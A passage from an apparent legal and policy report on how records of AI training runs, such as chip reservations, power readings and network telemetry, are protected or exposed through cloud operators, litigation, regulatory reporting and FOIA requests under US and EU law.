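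Developers provided some of the information under contract or in regular meetings. The staff also noted that operators may gain information by monitoring their customers and collecting usage metrics. At least one operator could see its partner's customer counts, and the documents show an operator viewing weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One company said that employees working inside the partner firm were the main way technical knowledge was passed on.

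The most relevant finding for workload records is that one operator expected its partnership to show it what AI infrastructure would need several years ahead, and expected this to help it compete. This is direct evidence that knowledge of a developer's computing needs has commercial value, and it supports giving reservations a high grade.

Developers that are not an operator's partners may be exposed too. Each of the three operators runs a platform on which businesses can use models from many developers, including the operator's own. At least one compared how often customers used its own models with how often they used other companies' models, and based business decisions on the results. The FTC staff pointed out that operators may have such data on any developer that sells through their platforms.

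None of this proves that an operator has used training telemetry against a customer. The published findings mostly concern revenue, product usage and technical knowledge that the partners had agreed to share. The staff studied only five companies, had their documents only up to September 2024, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lu found no public indication that the leading operators examine the details of models customers train on their machines. But operators have access to the telemetry and a motive to use it, and outsiders have little means of checking whether they do.

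The report's political weight is also doubtful. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls the report's significance uncertain under the second Trump administration. It cites a partly dissenting statement by two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days after that statement.

The FTC has nevertheless continued to investigate Microsoft. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), it sent information demands to at least half a dozen of the company's competitors early in 2026, asking about licensing and other business practices in cloud software and AI. The article does not mention the use of customers' telemetry.

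European law may soon offer more protection. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed to treat Amazon Web Services and Azure as gatekeepers, although they don't meet the Act's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Stan reported in October that the decision was in draft (*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, 2026).

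Article 6(2) of the Act prohibits a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they generate on its service. The ban includes data that the gatekeeper can infer from their commercial activities. That could include telemetry, which the standard contracts mostly don't cover. However, the ban applies to competitive use rather than disclosure, and it might not protect an American developer whose run takes place in Texas. Gatekeepers also have six months to comply after designation, so even a November 2026 decision would not bind the two companies before May 2027.

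### Controls inside the operator

A contractual promise is hard to enforce if the customer cannot tell whether the operator has kept it. Internal controls make misuse less likely, and some leave evidence of any that occurs.

Internal separation keeps a customer's records away from operator staff who could use them to compete with that customer. Engineers who maintain the cluster need the switch logs, but the team that trains the operator's own models does not. Sales staff need the bill and perhaps the next reservation, not second-by-second readings. The separation must also cover staff who move between teams, because an engineer who has spent a year fixing one developer's runs may remember how it divides its models. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts an employee has memorized can be trade secrets, while the EU directive leaves employees free to use skills and experience they acquired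 honestly. Such facts are hard to distinguish from skills and experience in practice, so an operator could make these engineers wait several months before they join its own model team.

Access logs help expose misuse by people who have permission to read the records. They show who opened which customer's data, when, and what they searched for. If someone outside the team reviews the log, employees can't look at data secretly. A developer that suspects misuse would need this evidence in court. The operator should therefore keep the access log for longer than the records it covers, because deleting both on the same day could leave no evidence that an employee copied a record.

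If customers hold the encryption keys, the operator cannot read their stored code, data or checkpoints. Neither can someone who bribes an employee of the operator or obtains an order against the operator alone. According to Lu, Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own keys. Confidential computing extends the protection to data that a chip is processing. But encryption hardly changes the size of a file, so someone who sees the storage log and the bill can still estimate the size of the model. Customer-held keys also don't hide power draw, network traffic or the number of chips.

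Short retention periods leave less for a thief, litigant or product manager to find later. The right period depends on why the operator collected the record. It might delete second-by-second readings 30 days after a run, once engineers have dealt with any faults, but keep the invoice for several years in case of a tax audit or dispute. US export rules generally require companies to keep relevant records for five years, which could include the ownership checks that an operator makes under the November 2026 rule. Keeping those checks doesn't require it to keep the switch logs. When a retention period ends, the operator also has to delete backups of the record and any copies that analysts have made.

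### When a lawsuit reaches the records

A court can override a deletion schedule during a lawsuit. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and cited the court's protective order as one of the safeguards for users. A copyright owner could similarly seek a compute operator's transfer logs to find out where a developer got its training data.

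US courts can order a company to produce records that are relevant to a case even if they are trade secrets, and the European Union's trade secrets directive leaves in place national rules that require disclosure to courts. Operators' contracts also allow them to comply with binding orders. Once a court has decided that the other side may have a record, the only safeguard left may be a protective order, which limits who may see the record and what they may do with it. Under the US federal rules, a judge who finds good cause can order that a trade secret be disclosed only in a specified way, or not at all.

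A developer may not be a party to the case. For example, another customer might sue the operator over slow service and request the cluster's network logs to show that neighboring jobs were taking up capacity. Those logs could reveal how the developer trains its models. The developer can't ask the court to restrict access to the logs unless it knows about the request, and the operator's standard promise to notify customers may not cover telemetry.

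A strong protective order would let only outside lawyers and approved experts see the raw records, and would bar those experts from advising competitors for a period afterward. They could examine the logs on a computer without an internet connection instead of receiving copies, and would have to destroy their notes when the case ended. The developer should be able to object to an expert before that person sees the records. Experts may still remember details such as the developer's batch size, even though a court can punish them for breaching the order. Protection may also weaken as the case proceeds, because US courts usually require stronger reasons to seal evidence at trial than to restrict it during the earlier exchange of documents.

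The operator can often protect records better by handing over less. In the dispute over slow service, it could replace customers' names with codes and give hourly traffic totals for each link, which may answer the question without showing the timing of any training step. In the copyright case, it could search the transfer logs for the plaintiff's servers and leave out every other supplier.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive requires that courts be able to restrict access to documents and hearings, but only in cases about the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret. In other cases, such as a copyright claim or a billing dispute, confidentiality depends on other national rules. When a court restricts access under the directive, it must still admit at least one individual from each party as well as the lawyers. A developer that sues a competitor over stolen switch logs may therefore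 have to let someone from the competitor read them.

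## Handing records to a regulator without losing trade-secret protection

A regulator usually demands records under a statute or a license condition, so no judge reviews the request beforehand and no protective order comes with it. Giving a secret to an agency does not by itself end trade secret protection. An owner loses that protection by telling people who have no duty to keep the secret, so whether it survives depends largely on what duty the agency has accepted.

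### Whether government may demand the record

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu considers whether a customer could use it to stop an operator from reporting on the customer's training runs.

Lu begins with who does the searching, because the Fourth Amendment binds the government and not private companies. But a company that searches mainly to help the government can count as its agent. Appeals courts have held that cloud companies do not become agents merely because they must report any child abuse images they find, since no law makes them look. By the same reasoning, an operator could report what it already knows about a training run without becoming an agent. It might become one if a new law made it inspect customers' jobs in ways it never had before.

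The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. Lu argues that encrypting code and data supports such an expectation, much as locking a briefcase does. The law professor Orin Kerr disagrees and compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, which courts have not treated as private. Lu replies that, unlike a language, which anyone can learn, a good encryption key is impossible to guess.

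The customer's main obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials but distinguished them from what is said on the call. Lu concludes that usage metrics, such as how much computing a customer bought, probably resemble the dialed numbers, while encrypted content probably keeps its protection. Courts disagree about whether customers give up privacy by accepting terms of service, but Lu found nothing in Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's terms warning customers that the operator would monitor their content for law enforcement.

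In the worked example, the government could therefore demand the bill for 20,000 chips over 90 days, but would probably need a warrant for the contents of the checkpoints. Telemetry doesn't fit clearly into either class. It resembles the phone company's list of numbers because the operator's equipment generates it for routine maintenance, but Jiang and colleagues showed that switch logs can reveal how a customer divided its model.

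The best precedent for protecting such records is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from his carriers. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the carriers owned the records. It relied on how much the records revealed about a person's life, how comprehensive they were, and the fact that a phone creates them automatically. But the Court called its decision narrow and left the third-party doctrine in place for ordinary business records.

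In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned about two hours of location data held by Google. The government argued that the suspect had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google, and that two hours of data revealed too little to matter. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority rejected both arguments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the vote was 6–3 and that users keep their protection even if they opted in to Google's location history.

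Some of this reasoning helps a developer. A customer cannot train a model without generating telemetry, and months of switch logs reveal far more than a bill does. But the holding, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns an individual's expectation of privacy in records of a phone's location. Telemetry exposes a company's valuable engineering information rather than intimate details about a person. The law firm alert *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) also stresses that *Carpenter* relied on the role of phones in modern life. Large-scale compute is not a comparable necessity for most people, and a company that rents 20,000 chips can negotiate terms or build its own data center.

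Lu also discusses *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that police had searched a home by measuring its heat with a thermal camera. Power and temperature readings similarly let an observer infer activity from outside. However, the ruling depended mainly on the special status of the home. A Fourth Amendment claim over telemetry would probably fail today, although *Chatrie* makes it stronger than it was when Lu wrote.

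The claim would be strongest against a law that required operators to run a classifier on telemetry and forward the jobs it flagged. The operator would then be searching at the government's request. If no employee had checked the flag, officials who opened the underlying records might also see more than the operator had. In child abuse cases, appeals courts are divided on whether officials need a warrant to open flagged files that no employee has checked.

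Operators can object on their own behalf too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court held that hotels must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they face a penalty. A rule on workload records should give operators the same chance.

### Facts, judgments and decryption tools

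An operator might also argue that a reporting rule forces it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Zauderer* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is not unduly burdensome. Lu expects a requirement to report customer names, payment details, and the time and computing used by a training run to pass this test.

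A rule requiring the operator to report whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks would be harder to defend, because the operator would have to guess at the model's purpose and abilities and would be reporting an opinion. Lu thinks a court would probably apply a stricter test.

The most intrusive rule would make operators write software to break their own encryption. Lu argues that this would compel speech, because courts have treated some computer code as expression and the operators have publicly promised not to build such tools. This part of the argument is weaker, because courts distinguish expressive code from code that merely performs a function. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it unlock a gunman's phone, also ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way.

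A ruling on drug-price reporting has since made the line between facts and judgments less clear. Oregon requires drug makers to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement, including the written explanations, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). It treated the reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary.

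The decision makes it easier to defend a duty to report chip-hours. It gives less support to a duty to judge customers' models, because a drug maker knows why it raised a price, while an operator may not know what a customer's model can do. The court also emphasized that the drugs were already on the market, but a workload record may concern a model that its developer never releases.

### When disclosure becomes a taking of property

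Even when the government has the right to demand a record, it may have to pay the owner for what it does with the record. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property.

Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. In 1978, Congress changed the pesticide law to let the agency publish much of this data and use it when assessing competitors' products. Monsanto sued. The Court found that whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy for each piece of data depended on when it had submitted the data.

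Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee secrecy. A general criminal statute already punished officials who leaked trade secrets without authority, but the Court did not read it as a guarantee that Congress would never authorize disclosure. Publishing data submitted before that date would therefore not be a taking.

From October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978, a company could mark its data as a trade secret, which barred the agency from publishing it, or from using it to assess a competitor's application without the company's consent. The Court treated this as an explicit guarantee on which Monsanto had relied. Congress could still change the law, but the government would owe compensation if the agency broke that guarantee by publishing or using the data.

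After September 30, 1978, companies knew before submitting anything that the agency could publish health and safety data and eventually use it to review competitors' applications. Monsanto could keep its data secret by not seeking a registration. If it submitted the data to obtain one, it accepted those terms and could not claim a taking.

The outcome depended on the statutory promise, since the data could have been equally secret and valuable in all three periods. Even with that promise, the Court would not block disclosure as long as Monsanto could sue for money afterward. A developer in the same position might receive compensation only after its rivals had read its switch logs.

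*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a government cannot always avoid liability by announcing its terms in advance. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law was an unconstitutional taking. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because the companies were already selling a lawful product and Massachusetts gave them nothing comparable to a pesticide registration. Another judge agreed only with the result, so the lead opinion carries less weight than a majority opinion.

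In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court similarly held that selling raisins across state lines is not a special benefit that government can grant in exchange for part of the crop. It is unclear whether courts would treat running a data center more like selling raisins or selling pesticides.

The Oregon drug case is less favorable to companies. The state may publish a trade secret that a company reports to it if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that every such publication would be a taking. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on the speech question, agreed on this point because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. Oregon had not published any of the claimed secrets when the court ruled, so a company could still bring a narrower claim if the state published one.

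The industry group PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (PhRMA, 2026). One question in its petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). If the Court answers yes, licensing alone might weaken an operator's claim. In June the Court asked the federal government whether to take the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

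### xAI's challenge in California

The closest AI case concerns publication, not reports to a regulator. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. The summaries must list the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points, which may be a range for datasets that keep changing. In December 2025, xAI sued, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak.

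On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

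xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had not published a decision as of November 28. The March order therefore remains the latest ruling on the claims, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not finally settle whether the law takes property.

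*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the law covers models released since 2022, before California enacted it. That helps xAI, because the timing is important under *Monsanto*. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries, and if California accepts those, xAI will find it hard to show that the law requires it to reveal anything valuable.

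A developer that objects to releasing workload records should be much more specific than xAI was about what a rival could infer from each field.

### What a licensing statute must say

If Congress required large operators to hold a license, a court might decide that they had accepted whatever disclosure the license law allowed. The drafters should therefore settle the terms before the first record arrives. *Monsanto* and the later cases suggest five provisions:

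- The statute should promise secrecy for specific kinds of records, including telemetry and anything officials infer from it, and list the exceptions. A general exception for the public interest could undo the promise.
- Any later change that weakens the promise should apply only to records that operators submit after the change. Otherwise, a company might have to give up the secret and sue for compensation.
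- The statute should restrict use as well as publication. A regulator may need to compare two developers' records to check whether a report is plausible, but it should not use one developer's records to help another train more efficiently.
- Customers should have their own right to mark records and object to their release. Monsanto owned the secrets it submitted and received the registration. Here the operator receives the license, but many of the secrets belong to its customers. A court might hold that customers accepted the terms by renting from a licensed operator, while they could reply, relying on *Philip Morris*, that the government had given them nothing in return.
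- The agency should notify the operator and the customer before any release, with enough time for them to go to court, because money afterward cannot restore a secret.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most capable models, provides part of this protection. Sokhansanj notes that it lets developers remove trade secrets from documents they publish and keeps those secrets out of the government's public reports.

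The promise of confidentiality in federal export law is more qualified. The Commerce Department must keep information in license applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. An exporter that submits a list of remote users with its application therefore has more protection than Monsanto had before 1972. But a court could read the exception as a warning that the list might be released, as Judge Bea read Oregon's exception.

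### The duties on officials

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, is the criminal statute that did not help Monsanto. It applies to federal officers and employees who disclose business information they learned through their work. It covers information about operations and expenditures as well as trade secrets, so it would include most workload records. It is separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by government bodies.

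An official who violates the Trade Secrets Act faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both, and must be removed from office. But the Act applies only to disclosures not "authorized by law". In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation can authorize disclosure if Congress gave the agency power to issue it and the agency followed the proper procedure. The Court also held that companies cannot sue under the Act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their records.

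The Act protects records even less once they leave the federal government. It does not bind state officials and covers only a few narrow groups outside federal employment, so an ordinary contractor may face no criminal penalty under it.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The article protects the figures on training compute and energy use that developers of general-purpose models give to the authorities.

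Exceptions in Article 78 let authorities exchange information and warnings with each other and supply evidence under criminal law. Authorities may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article sets no prison term or fine for an official who leaks a record, so punishment depends on other EU or national rules. Article 78's limits on collection and storage are still stronger than anything in the US Trade Secrets Act, which applies only after an official has disclosed something.

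### Steps at the handover

The operator should tell the customer as soon as it receives a demand for any workload records, unless the law forbids it. The customer knows which fields would expose its design and may want to challenge the demand.

They should then work out the least they can disclose to satisfy the demand. If the regulator wants to know whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the operator in the worked example can estimate the total and answer no. If the regulator needs to check the calculation, the operator can add the number of chips, the hours and the average utilization. The regulator does not need checkpoint sizes or switch logs for that. Once an agency has a record, it may have to search for it in response to a public request and then rely on an exemption to withhold it.

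Whoever submits the records should mark the sensitive fields, identify whose secrets they are, and explain briefly what a competitor could learn from them. They should also give a date for reviewing the marks. For a chip reservation, that could be the date the model is released. Marking every page makes the marks less useful. Drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon by May 2020, and officials who receive that many cannot easily tell which ones matter.

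Before sending anything, the operator should ask the agency to confirm in writing which law protects the records, who will read them, how long the agency will keep them, and whether it will give notice before releasing them. Written confirmation is weaker than the guarantee in *Monsanto*, because an official cannot promise to ignore a statute that requires disclosure, but it is useful evidence that the operator supplied the records in confidence. If the agency refuses and the demand is binding, the operator can state its understanding of the terms in a cover letter and keep a copy.

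The written terms should also cover anyone who might receive the records later. The agency should share only the fields another agency needs, and only after that agency accepts the same restrictions. A state agency may have to answer requests under its own public records law, so the federal agency should check that law before sending anything. Contractors should sign confidentiality agreements that the operator and customer can enforce, and should read the records on the agency's computers without keeping copies. The agency should also ask whether its contractors advise other AI developers, because people who understand switch logs well enough to audit them may well work for the customer's competitors.

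## Answering a freedom-of-information request for the records

Once a federal agency holds a workload record, anyone can request a copy, including a newspaper or a rival AI developer. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and the requester does not have to give a reason.

Suppose the Commerce Department had a reporting rule like the one it proposed in September 2024, except that operators had to report every customer's training run above 10^26 FLOP. A journalist requests all the reports. One covers the developer from the earlier example, which has now used its 60,000 reserved H100 chips for 120 days, performing about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The report lists the developer, the data center, the type and number of chips, the dates, the average utilization and the total FLOP. The operator attached hourly power readings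 and a summary of network traffic to support its figures.

FOIA covers only records that an agency has obtained and controls, so the journalist cannot get logs that stayed with the operator. The department also doesn't have to create new records, such as a table of yearly totals. It has 20 working days to decide, with a short extension for difficult requests, but agencies often miss that deadline. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the government received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one. After that long, a reservation for future chips may no longer be worth hiding. But the operator can't rely on delay, because the journalist can sue once the deadline has passed.

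### What "confidential" means in Exemption 4

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and any commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that an agency obtained from outside the federal government. The term "trade secret" is narrower here than in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that decides many FOIA cases, limits it to secret plans, formulas, processes and devices used in making products. A developer's method of dividing a model over thousands of chips might qualify, but a chip reservation would not. Operators would therefore mostly have to show that their reports are commercial and confidential.

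Withholding the records would have been harder before 2019. Under a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision, *National Parks*, information was confidential only if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. In 1992 the court dropped this test for information that companies gave voluntarily, but kept it for information they had to provide.

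The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of all stores that accepted food stamps, and each store's yearly food-stamp sales over five years. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Department of Agriculture released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the sales figures. After a two-day trial, a judge found the department's predictions of competitive harm too speculative and ordered it to release the figures. The department decided not to appeal. A trade group for grocers then joined the case, appealed in its place, and eventually won in the Supreme Court.

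The Court held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. A company must at least keep the information closely held, as the stores did. The Court did not decide whether the government must also have given some assurance of privacy, because the sales figures met that condition too. The Department of Agriculture had long promised in its regulations to keep them secret.

Because of this uncertainty, the Department of Justice advises agencies to consider both how the company treats the information and what the government led it to expect. The government can assure confidentiality expressly, for example in a regulation, a website notice or a letter, or implicitly through context, such as an agency's long practice of protecting similar records. But if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the information, the information stops being confidential when the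 company submits it.

Whether the records are confidential would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the reporting rule. If the rule included a promise to keep chip counts secret, they would almost certainly be confidential. If it included a plan to publish the names of all developers above the threshold, Exemption 4 would not protect those names. If the rule didn't address disclosure, the operator would need to show that the industry keeps figures such as chip counts private. Meta's publication of its Llama 3 figures would weaken that claim, as would any announcement by the operator to its investors about the 60,000-chip contract.

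*Argus Leader* also leaves open whose treatment of the information matters when an operator reports on a customer. The Court referred in one place to information that the "person imparting it" keeps private, and in another to information that its "owner" treats as private. Each grocery store in that case was both, but here the operator imparts the information and the developer owns much of it. If the operator had published the size of the contract without the developer's permission, a court might have to choose between the two phrases.

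### Whether a workload record is commercial

Information can be secret without being commercial, a distinction Judge Johnstone explained for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). A news organization had requested reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected, arguing that staff numbers reveal how much a company can produce. For example, a security firm sells hours of guarding, so its number of guards limits what it can sell.

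The panel ordered the Labor Department to release the reports. Under its test, information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. A count of guards is only indirectly connected with sales, because sales also depend on schedules, wages and other costs. The panel added that competitive harm is not part of the test, so a company can't make a record commercial by proving that its release would hurt the company.

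The report of a rented training run should pass this test easily because it describes a sale of computing by the operator. Judge Johnstone listed customers' identities, prices, and the number and type of goods among the things courts treat as commercial. Power readings and network traffic are less certain to pass. The operator could argue that they describe the service it sold, while the journalist could reply that they only describe how some machines ran.

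Google or Meta might have more trouble showing that their records are commercial information. When a company trains a model on its own chips, it sells nothing, so its chip count seems similar to the security firm's count of guards. The company could argue that courts have also protected forecasts of future business and descriptions of commercial strengths. It might do better to argue that its training methods are trade secrets, which don't have to pass the test for commercial information. That argument could still be hard to win if the record gives only a number of chip-hours.

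The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, including California. A requester can generally sue either in Washington, D.C., or in the district where they live, so a journalist in San Francisco could choose a court that must follow it. The Labor Department's case continued after the July 2025 decision. *Ninth Circuit Decision on EEO-1 Reports Is In*, an article by Mitchell from the law firm Jackson Lewis, describes a further procedural development after a long delay. An operator's lawyer should check for later orders before relying on the ruling or discounting it.

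### Harm and partial release

Since 2016, Congress has allowed an agency to withhold exempt information only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Some trial judges have held that the loss of secrecy is enough harm under Exemption 4. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit instead required harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. That restores part of the inquiry that *Argus Leader* had ended, although the harm need not be "substantial".

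Judge Johnstone did not decide how the 2016 requirement works with Exemption 4. The panel also did not decide whether the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime to leak business secrets, counts as a law that prohibits release. If it does, an agency might not have to show harm for most confidential business information.

An operator should assume that it has to show harm from release, although the developer would suffer most of it. A court that follows *Seife* literally could ask how release would harm the operator itself. The operator could answer that customers would move their training elsewhere if its reports made their plans public. It should include the developer's own explanation of what a rival could infer from each field, because this is the best evidence that customers would leave.

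The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In the imagined case, releasing a developer's name would reveal that it had completed a run above 10^26 FLOP, even if the numbers were blacked out, because the journalist asked only for runs of that size. Releasing the location could also identify the developer if only one customer at that data center had access to 60,000 chips.

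The table gives a likely outcome for each part of the file if only Exemption 4 protects it. The judgments assume that the developer has not announced the run and that the rule contained no notice to operators that the records would be published.

| Part of the file | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blank form and instructions | Release | The department wrote them, and they reveal nothing about any customer |
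| Type of chip | Release | Rivals usually know it already |
| Developer's name | Withhold | It reveals a run above the threshold |
| Data center | Withhold if it would identify the developer | Few sites can host such a run |
| Number of chips, dates and total FLOP | Withhold, at least until the model's release | They reveal the scale and timing of the project |
| Average utilization | Withhold | It makes estimates of the model more accurate |
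| Power readings and network traffic | Withhold, though a court might not consider them commercial | They could reveal how the developer designed the run |

If the developer later publishes the number of chips and the length of the run, the department will have little reason to withhold those figures, though it could still withhold the network traffic. FOIA sets no date on which a business secret expires, so a later requester can ask the department to reconsider the record.

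If the journalist sues, the department would normally have to provide a *Vaughn* index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. With so few runs above 10^26 FLOP, an ordinary index could reveal how many there were and roughly when they took place. To limit this, the department could group the reports into categories or ask the judge to read a more detailed index in private.

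### Who gets to object

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to warn a company before releasing information that the company may regard as confidential, and to give it a reasonable time to object. If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why in writing and tell the company the release date in advance. The company can mark sensitive information when it submits a record, and the marks normally last for ten years. Agencies can skip the notice in some cases, such as when they have already decided to withhold the record or the information is lawfully public.

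The order uses the wording of the old test, referring to information whose release could cause substantial competitive harm. According to the Department of Justice, many agencies instead follow the department's own model and give notice whenever Exemption 4 might apply.

A company's objection can determine whether its records are released. In the workforce case, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that didn't object. It had announced the request in the Federal Register, as agencies may do when many companies are involved, so a contractor that wasn't checking the Register could have missed its chance to object.

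In the imagined case, the Commerce Department would notify the operator, because the operator submitted the report. The executive order doesn't clearly require the department to notify the developer. The Justice Department's model regulation defines a submitter as anyone who provides information "directly or indirectly", and the developer could argue that it provided the information through the operator. An official with hundreds of requests to answer may not consider that possibility. The operator might not tell the developer either, and if it sells competing models, it has less reason to oppose the release of the developer's secrets.

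The reporting rule should close this gap by treating both companies as submitters. The form could include a contact address for the customer, and the department could send notices to both companies on the same day. Until then, a developer's contract should require the operator to forward any notice within one working day, because the time to object may be only a week or two.

If the department decides to release the report anyway, either company can sue to stop it. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit, and its rules come from *Chrysler v. Brown*, the 1979 decision on the Trade Secrets Act. Chrysler had given the government reports on its workforce and its affirmative action program, and sued when the Defense Logistics Agency proposed to release some of them. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. Chrysler therefore couldn't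 base its suit on Exemption 4 alone, but it could ask a court under the Administrative Procedure Act to decide whether releasing the records would break some other law.

Such a court usually considers only the material the agency had when it decided, so the developer should put its evidence into the objection, including the arithmetic for estimating the model's size from 60,000 chips. The developer would also need a judge to suspend the release of the records before the date in the notice.

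If the department refuses the request and the journalist sues, the developer can also ask to join the case, as the grocers' group did in *Argus Leader*. This is particularly useful if the department stops defending the secret before the case ends.

### Two statutes that promise secrecy

Exemption 3 protects records that another statute requires the government to withhold. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set criteria for withholding, or specify the types of information to be withheld. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 explicitly. The agency doesn't have to show that the information is commercial, and the 2016 harm requirement doesn't apply to Exemption 3. A secrecy statute therefore protects workload records much better than Exemption 4 does.

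The Commerce Department could collect training reports under two laws that contain a secrecy clause. The September 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about the industries that national defense depends on. Section 705(d) of that act protects this information. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the chip export rules now in force, and its secrecy clause is section 1761(h).

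| | Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information obtained under section 705 | Information from license applications, reporting and record-keeping duties, investigations and other operations under the Act |
| What triggers it | The president deems the information confidential, or the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment | Nothing further; protection is automatic |
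| When officials may release the information | The president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense | The Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest |
| Disclosure to Congress | Not mentioned | Required if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks |

Both laws leave officials some discretion to release the information if they make the required finding. Appeals courts nevertheless accepted a similar clause in an earlier export law as a valid basis for withholding under Exemption 3, because it specified the kind of information it covered. Section 1761(h) is a stronger basis for withholding than section 705(d) because it names Exemption 3. Section 705(d) doesn't have to name it, because Congress passed the Defense Production Act long before that requirement took effect in 2009.

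In the imagined case, the operator would have to ask for confidential treatment under section 705(d). The clause gives that right to whoever furnishes the information, so a request from the developer alone might not count. A rule-maker could avoid this problem by stating in the regulation that the government deems every report confidential. Anyone who willfully violates section 705(d) faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

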